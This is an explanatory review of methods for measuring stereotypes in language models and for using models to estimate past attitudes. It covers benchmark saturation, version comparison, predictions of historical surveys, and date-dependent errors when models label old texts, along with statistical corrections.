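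Le Jeune and colleagues also tested the effect of adding instructions to prompts. A sentence asking for "fairness and objectivity" had almost no effect, but one telling the model not to rely on stereotypes reduced the number of harmful associations. Companies give their chatbots standing instructions that users don't see, so changing one sentence in those instructions could alter the measured bias even if the model stayed the same.

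#### What the count leaves out

The number of harmful associations is a crude measure of change. If a lift falls from 2.1 to 1.9, the association drops out of the count, though the stories have hardly changed. The lift also can't exceed 1/*P*(*b*), so a characteristic shared by more than half of all main characters can never reach a lift of 2.

This could distort a comparison of versions, because a new version that wrote about women more often would seem to have fewer stereotypes about them. On the project's web page, Le Jeune and colleagues report that 60% of GPT-5.4's main characters were women, while 60% of GPT-5 Mini's were men. When 60% of characters are women, the highest possible lift for women is 1.67. If that share also holds in the stories where the prompt sets the job, GPT-5.4 could make every administrative assistant a woman and the association would still not count.

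The ratings have weaknesses too. The raters called the link between living in a city and having no children harmful, but not the link between childhood and homelessness. Each association got only about eight ratings, so some of these judgements are probably noise. Other associations rated harmful reflect real patterns, such as the link between low income and little education. Le Jeune and colleagues count them because repeating such patterns can still reinforce prejudice. As a result, a model that describes poverty accurately will have trouble reaching zero harmful associations.

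### When a benchmark wears out

Le Jeune and colleagues report that a Claude Opus model scored 99.7% on BBQ, but that Claude Opus 4.6 produced more harmful associations than most of the other Anthropic and OpenAI models. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score almost perfectly on it. It can no longer rank them or measure further progress, and a steady score near 100% doesn't show that bias is stable.

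A test score can improve in at least three ways:

- **The associations weaken.** The model then does better on indirect tests as well.
- **The model learns the right response to one kind of question.** In BBQ's unclear cases, that means answering that there isn't enough information. The score would stay high on new questions of the same kind, but the model could still use stereotypes elsewhere.
- **The model learns the questions themselves.** BBQ has been public for years, so its questions may be in the training text. The score would then fall on new questions, even if they had the same format.

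The results from word lists, dialects and stories count against the first explanation, at least as a full account. They don't distinguish between the other two, because none of these studies compared old BBQ questions with new ones. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which are older than BBQ, have the same problem.

The improvement on BBQ is still useful, because someone who asks a chatbot which of two strangers committed a crime is better off with a model that doesn't guess. But a model writing a story can't answer "not enough information", because the main character needs an age, a job and a home. Le Jeune and colleagues' prompt asks for many such details, so the model has little choice but to supply them. A model can therefore pass BBQ and still fail the story test.

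### What a sound comparison of versions needs

Researchers should use identical prompts for every version, including the order of the questions, the language, the standing instructions and the reasoning setting. If one of these changes along with the model, they can't tell which change affected the score.

Researchers also need repeated runs and several wordings. With *k* wordings and *n* runs of each, the standard error of a version's average score is

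$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{kn}}$$

where *σ<sub>w</sub>* is how much the score varies between wordings and *σ<sub>r</sub>* is how much it varies between runs of the same wording. Suppose that these are 0.6 and 0.8. One wording with 100 runs gives a standard error of 0.61, because extra runs do nothing about the wording. Ten wordings with ten runs each take the same number of answers and give 0.21. If both versions get the same wordings, any effect that a wording has on both of them also cancels out of the drift.

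To check whether exposure to a test's items has inflated a model's scores, a researcher can write more items than the test needs and keep half of them private. For example, if the old version of the model gets 80% right on both halves, and the new version gets 98% on the public half and 88% on the private half, the model has improved by about 8 points on questions of this kind. The other 10 points of the gain on the public half probably come from exposure to those items.

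Researchers can give a new test only to model versions that are still available. Companies withdraw commercial models, so it is worth saving every raw answer and including a few open models, which anyone can store and run again later. It also helps to test the same dated version twice, some months apart. If its scores differ by more than the normal variation between runs, something has changed under the same version name.

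Finally, the scoring method has to stay the same. Many researchers now use one model to judge the answers of another. In StereoTales, models' ratings of harm correlated with people's ratings at 0.62, but the models underrated the harm of stereotypes about income, education and age and slightly overrated the harm of those about gender. If a researcher switches to a newer judge model halfway through a series, the measured bias could change even if the models under test gave the same answers.

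## Asking present-day language models about past attitudes

Asking a present-day language model what Canadians thought about abortion in 1999 takes much less work than training a model only on old text. But in recent tests, present-day models estimated changes in attitudes poorly, even though their training text includes survey reports and histories as well as writing from the period. They usually got the direction of a large change right but predicted less than half of its size, and quite often they gave exactly the same answer for both of the years being compared.

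Researchers also use present-day models to label old documents, for example as hostile or friendly to migrants. The model then doesn't have to recall what people thought, but if its mistakes depend on a document's age, they can produce a false trend.

### Predicting old surveys

*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 408 questions from two international survey programmes, covering topics such as religion, democracy and gender roles. Each of the 10,360 test items pairs an older and a newer survey result for the same question in the same country. The results come from 72 countries and date from 1985 to 2022. Only some of the questions concern social groups, so the test covers attitudes in general, not just bias.

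The prompt names the country and the year and asks what percentage of people would choose each answer. The two prompts for a pair differ only in the year.

#### The distance between two sets of answers

Comparing only the most common answer would miss how many people chose each of the others. One survey asked people in Bangladesh whether army rule is a good or bad way to govern the country. For each answer, the running total in the table is the share of people who chose it or any answer above it.

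| Answer | 1996 | 2018 | Running total, 1996 | Running total, 2018 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0% | 13.1% | 1.0 | 13.1 | 12.1 |
| Fairly good | 5.8% | 25.9% | 6.8 | 39.0 | 32.2 |
| Fairly bad | 23.1% | 22.2% | 29.9 | 61.2 | 31.3 |
| Very bad | 70.1% | 38.9% | 100 | 100 | 0 |

"Very bad" was the most common answer both times, although its share fell by almost half. To capture such changes, Saha and colleagues use the normalized Wasserstein distance. For *K* equally spaced answers, it is

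$$W(p,q)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\left|F_p(j)-F_q(j)\right|$$

where *F<sub>p</sub>*(*j*) and *F<sub>q</sub>*(*j*) are the two running totals at answer *j*, written as fractions. In Bangladesh the gaps add up to 0.756, and dividing by 3 gives a distance of about 0.25. The distance would be 1 if everyone had moved from one end of the scale to the other. It takes the order of the answers into account, so a person who moves from "very bad" to "very good" adds three times as much as one who moves to "fairly bad".

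A US survey asked how much conflict there was between unemployed people and people with jobs. The most common answer changed from "not very strong" in 1987 to "strong" in 1992. But the running totals differed by only 2.8, 4.0 and 0.5 percentage points, so the distance, which is the average of these differences, is 0.024. Saha and colleagues count anything up to 0.03 as stable, because that much variation can come from who happened to be surveyed. About a quarter of the pairs are stable by this rule, and 390 have a distance of 0.20 or more.

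#### Much the same picture for both years

A model might fail simply because it has no information about a country. Saha and colleagues therefore also asked each question without a year and kept the three quarters of cases in which the model's answer came closest to the results of at least one survey.

Among the remaining pairs with a real change, both of a model's predictions were closer to the answers from the same year in 80% to 87% of cases, depending on the model. That year was the older one almost as often as the newer one, so the models didn't simply describe the present every time. Each prediction was closer to the answers from its own year in only 9% to 15% of cases.

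The next table gives the range across the six models. The last two columns show medians, excluding pairs for which the model gave identical predictions. Direction is the cosine between the predicted and real changes in the running totals, so a value of 1 means that both changes have the same direction.

| Real change | Identical predictions for both years | Predicted change divided by real change | Direction |
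|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 to 0.10 | 16% to 56% | 0.60 to 0.95 | 0.21 to 0.50 |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 12% to 46% | 0.38 to 0.50 | 0.71 to 0.88 |
| 0.20 or more | 10% to 33% | 0.26 to 0.40 | 0.84 to 0.92 |

The models seem to capture a smaller share of larger changes, but only when the identical predictions are left out. With them included, the median for Llama 3.3 70B is about 0.3 in every row. The weak results for direction in the first row may also be partly due to the surveys, because a change of 0.04 could be mostly sampling error.

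A steady prediction isn't good evidence that attitudes were steady, because the models often predicted no change when attitudes had changed a lot. They also predicted a noticeable change, above 0.03, for 30% to 36% of the stable pairs.

For changes below 0.10, Saha and colleagues found that a model's undated answer, used for both years, was within 0.10 of both surveys slightly more often than its dated answers were. A single answer can't be close to two results that are far apart, so this doesn't work for large changes. Among pairs with a change of 0.20 or more, the undated answer never came within 0.10 of both surveys, while the dated answers did in 10% to 20% of cases.

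On average, naming the year had almost no effect on accuracy. When attitudes had changed by 0.20 or more, naming the older year reduced the error by 0.03 to 0.05. Naming the newer year hardly helped, however much attitudes had changed. Leaving the year out didn't reliably produce answers that reflect present attitudes. When Llama's undated answers could match either of two surveys, they were closer to the newer one only 55% of the time.

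#### Family and politics

The models did best on questions about the family, which are the closest to the gender stereotypes that researchers measure in books. For changes of at least 0.10, they predicted the right direction in 94% of these pairs. For democracy and social inequality, they were right about half the time. On World Values Survey questions, the models were about equally accurate for Western countries and for the Middle East and North Africa when attitudes were stable. After large changes, they got both years right in 35% of pairs for Western countries but 16% for the Middle East and North Africa.

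The six models had to reply with numbers alone, and none is among the strongest of late 2026. A model that could reason first or look up the survey would probably do better. But researchers can look up an existing survey themselves, and the test gives little reason to trust a model's answer for a year that has no survey.

### National values over two decades

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested somewhat newer models on 40 countries surveyed between about 1999 and 2023. It combined ten questions from the World Values Survey into two dimensions. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with economic and physical security to an emphasis on tolerance, equality and self-expression. The two dimensions give each country a position on a map in each survey, and its positions over time form a path.

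They asked each model every question ten times and averaged the answers.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from a country's latest position | 0.177 | 0.193 | 0.153 | 0.238 |
| Average lag behind the latest survey, in years | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Share of real movement, in ten countries with a clear direction | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
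| Timing score | 0.085 | 0.049 | 0.123 | 0.003 |
| Reversals reproduced, out of six | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The distances in the first row are fairly small compared with the average country's distance from the centre of the map, which is 0.40. All four models therefore estimated countries' current positions reasonably well.

Daryani and colleagues measured how far a model's answers lag behind current attitudes by asking about a country without naming a year, then finding the survey that best matched the model's answer. The figures probably overstate how dated the models are. The best match can be the latest survey or an older one but never a future one, so any random error adds to the lag. Picking one of a country's three or four surveys at random would give an average lag of a little over one survey, and the models' lags were 0.67 to 0.97 surveys. On average, though, the latest survey fit best,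 and the fit got worse with each older one.

When the prompts named the years, the models underestimated how much attitudes had changed in the ten countries with a clear direction of change, showing only about half to two thirds of the real change. Across all 36 countries that changed noticeably, the underestimate was statistically clear only for Claude and GPT. All four models also overestimated change in the four most stable countries, but four countries are too few to show a general pattern.

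For 83% to 92% of countries, the overall direction of a model's movement was within 90 degrees of the real one. Nearly every country moved towards secular values and self-expression, so a model could score well by moving them all that way.

Daryani and colleagues therefore compared each of a model's steps between two surveys with the real step over the same years, then shuffled the model's steps between periods and compared them again. The timing score is the average cosine similarity in the right order minus the average after shuffling. It was clearly above zero for Gemini, barely above zero for Claude, and indistinguishable from zero for GPT and Qwen, even though Qwen moved countries furthest. The test is weak because most countries had only two steps to shuffle. In the 14 countries with three steps, GPT's score was also above zero.

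In India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe, values moved one way and then turned back sharply. To count as reproducing a reversal, a model's answers had to turn by at least 120 degrees at the same survey and cover at least half the real distance around the turn. The models' answers met both conditions in 4 of 24 cases. For Zimbabwe, Claude's answers turned by 150 degrees at the right time but covered only 19% of the distance.

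Naming the latest survey year made almost no difference to how closely a model matched that survey. This result is weaker than those on movement, because a model asked about a country without a year would presumably describe the present anyway. Daryani and colleagues also point out that a model may contain information about the past that a simple dated question does not bring out.

Underwood and colleagues found that commercial models exaggerate historical differences when they write in the voice of someone from the past, so a researcher can't correct a model's answers by assuming that the real change was always larger.

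### Labelling dated text

A model that labels documents makes two kinds of error: it misses some hostile documents and wrongly flags some others. If *p<sub>t</sub>* is the true share of hostile documents in year *t*, the share that the model reports is

$$m_t=s_t\,p_t+f_t\,(1-p_t)$$

Here *s<sub>t</sub>* is the share of hostile documents that the model catches, and *f<sub>t</sub>* is the share of the others that it wrongly flags. If both rates stay constant, the measured change is the real change multiplied by *s* − *f*, so it looks smaller than it was. If the rates vary with the date, the measured share can show a trend even if *p<sub>t</sub>* never changed.

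#### Hate speech on Reddit

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on English-language Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 that people had labelled as hateful or not. It measured each model with an F1 score, which combines the share of hateful posts the model caught with the share of its flagged posts that were hateful. GPT-4o scored best overall, but its F1 score for hateful posts fell from 0.76 on posts from 2017 to 0.60 on posts from 2022. Most of the other models also did worse on the later posts.

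Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models rely too much on older meanings of words such as *gammon*, which used to mean ham and became a political insult. In a separate test, they replaced a word in each of 341 sentences with a newly coined word or a new sense of an existing one, without changing the sentence's meaning. GPT-4o changed its label for 9% of the sentences.

However, an F1 score for hateful posts also falls when such posts become rarer, because false alarms then make up more of what the model flags. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, never labeled any post hateful, so its scores depend only on the share of posts that were hateful. Those scores imply that the share was about half in 2017 and 29% in 2022. Given these shares, GPT-4o's scores imply that it caught about 81% of the hateful posts in both years and wrongly flagged about 31% of the other posts in 2017 and 36% in 2022.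 Most of the drop in its F1 score therefore came from the changing mix of posts rather than from worse performance by the model.

In the same figures, the share of posts that humans labeled hateful fell by about 20 percentage points. GPT-4o's labels would have shown a fall from about 55% to 49%, less than a third as much. GPT-4o's errors would have halved the measured fall even if their rates had stayed constant, and the growing number of false alarms shrank it further. Part of the mismatch may arise because GPT-4o was prompted to find "toxic" posts, a broader category than hateful ones.

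Standard tests of hate speech detection don't predict which model will do well on dated posts. The models' rankings on four such tests correlated at −0.15 to −0.28 with their rankings on the Reddit posts, and none of these correlations was distinguishable from zero.

In much older text, models may make the opposite error and find hostility where there was none. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, warn that models tend to treat a word that is offensive today as if it had always been offensive. A researcher using such a model could wrongly conclude that writers became less hostile to a group when they had only stopped using a word that was once neutral. Scoring old books with modern word ratings causes a similar problem. When Franzese and colleagues built a list of words that became insults, they showed the model each word's definitions but not the word itself.

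#### Five centuries of German weather

Errors of this kind are hard to measure for attitudes, because nobody has a reliable score for how hostile a text from 1600 was. Weather records offer a better check, because climate historians have rated past months in Germany from −3 (very cold) to 3 (very warm), using a method calibrated against thermometer readings. *Who Warmed the Archives?* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) had six models rate 702 passages from 1500 to 2000 on this scale and subtracted the historians' ratings from the models'.

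All six models' ratings became warmer relative to the historians' as the passages became more recent. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated months 0.33 points too cold in sixteenth-century passages and 1.01 points too warm in those from 1900 to 1949. These errors would produce an apparent warming of 1.3 points between the two periods even if the historians' ratings had stayed the same. A line fitted to the errors across all passages rose by 0.34 points a century for Gemini and by 0.13 to 0.27 for the other models.

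Creanga and Dinu suspected that the models were applying what they had learned about modern warming. They removed four-digit years and phrases such as *Anno Domini* from the passages and ran four of the models again, but the trends hardly changed. They take this as a sign that the models rely on present-day knowledge whatever the text's date. The test doesn't settle the cause, because the spelling and style still show roughly how old a passage is. Old spelling also makes the early passages harder to understand.

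The sample also changes at 1900. Earlier passages are balanced between cold, neutral and warm months, but later ones aren't. For Gemini, the trend remained in the cold months alone, so the change in the sample can't explain all of it.

A passage's date explains only 1% to 5% of the variation in the models' errors. This effect hardly matters for a single passage, but averaging thousands of passages removes the random errors and leaves the error related to date.

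### Detecting a false trend with human labels

A model with high overall accuracy can still produce a false trend. In the invented example below, a model labels documents about an immigrant group, and the true share of hostile documents never changes.

| | 1900s | 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that are hostile | 20% | 20% |
| Hostile documents that the model catches | 80% | 80% |
| Other documents that it wrongly flags | 15% | 5% |
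| Documents that it labels hostile | 28% | 20% |
| Labels that are correct | 84% | 92% |

The model is right 88% of the time on average, yet it shows hostility falling by 8 percentage points.

To find such an error, researchers can draw a random sample of documents from each decade, have people label them without seeing the model's answers, and compare the two sets of labels decade by decade. Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026), in *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, explain how to use the same sample to correct the result. In its simplest form, the corrected share for a decade is

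$$\hat p_t=\operatorname{mean}_{\text{all}}(m_i)-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{labelled}}(m_i-h_i)$$

where *m<sub>i</sub>* is the model's label for document *i* and *h<sub>i</sub>* is the human one, with 1 for hostile and 0 for not. (Johansen and colleagues leave the hand-labelled documents out of the first average, which makes little difference in a large collection.) In the example, the model overstates hostility by 8 points in the 1900s and by nothing in the 1990s, where its false alarms and misses cancel out. Subtracting these errors gives 20% for both decades.

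The samples have to be fairly large. With 200 labelled documents per decade, the margin of error for the change is about 7 points, just small enough to expose a false fall of 8 points more often than not. With 50 per decade, it is about 13 points. For the 1900s, the model makes so many mistakes that the corrected figure is barely more precise than an estimate from the 200 human labels alone. The model's labels are therefore least useful for older documents, which may be the ones researchers need most help with.

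*LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) uses a more elaborate version of this correction. It covers about 63,000 sentences that mention migrants, from 1867 to 2025. Trained assistants labelled 2,184 of them, spread across the decades, as showing solidarity with migrants, opposition to it, both or neither. The correction gives a labelled sentence more weight if the assistants labelled only a small share of the sentences from its decade.

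The models' raw labels overstated how often solidarity was based on belonging to the same community. In the human labels, it was more often based on compassion for people in need, and the corrected trends came closer to this. The corrected trends show fairly high solidarity in the years after the Second World War and a marked rise in opposition to it since 2015.

Human labels also become less reliable as the text gets older. The assistants' agreement on the first batch of sentences was 0.62, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a second batch, from the 1860s to the 1950s, it was 0.47. GPT-5's F1 score fell from 0.71 on the first batch to 0.58 on the second. It matched the assistants' own score on the older sentences only because they agreed with one another so much less.

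If the annotators misread old language in the same way as the model, the comparison will show no error and the false trend will remain. Johansen and colleagues therefore recommend annotators who know the period and the source. They had GPT-5.5 look for emotions in 200 paragraphs from seventeenth-century English books and compared its answers with their own. Its answers matched theirs 94% of the time on six basic emotions, but its F1 score, which isn't inflated by the many paragraphs where an emotion is absent, was only about 0.7. It did worst on irony, and missing irony can mean mistaking an attack on a group for praise, or the reverse.
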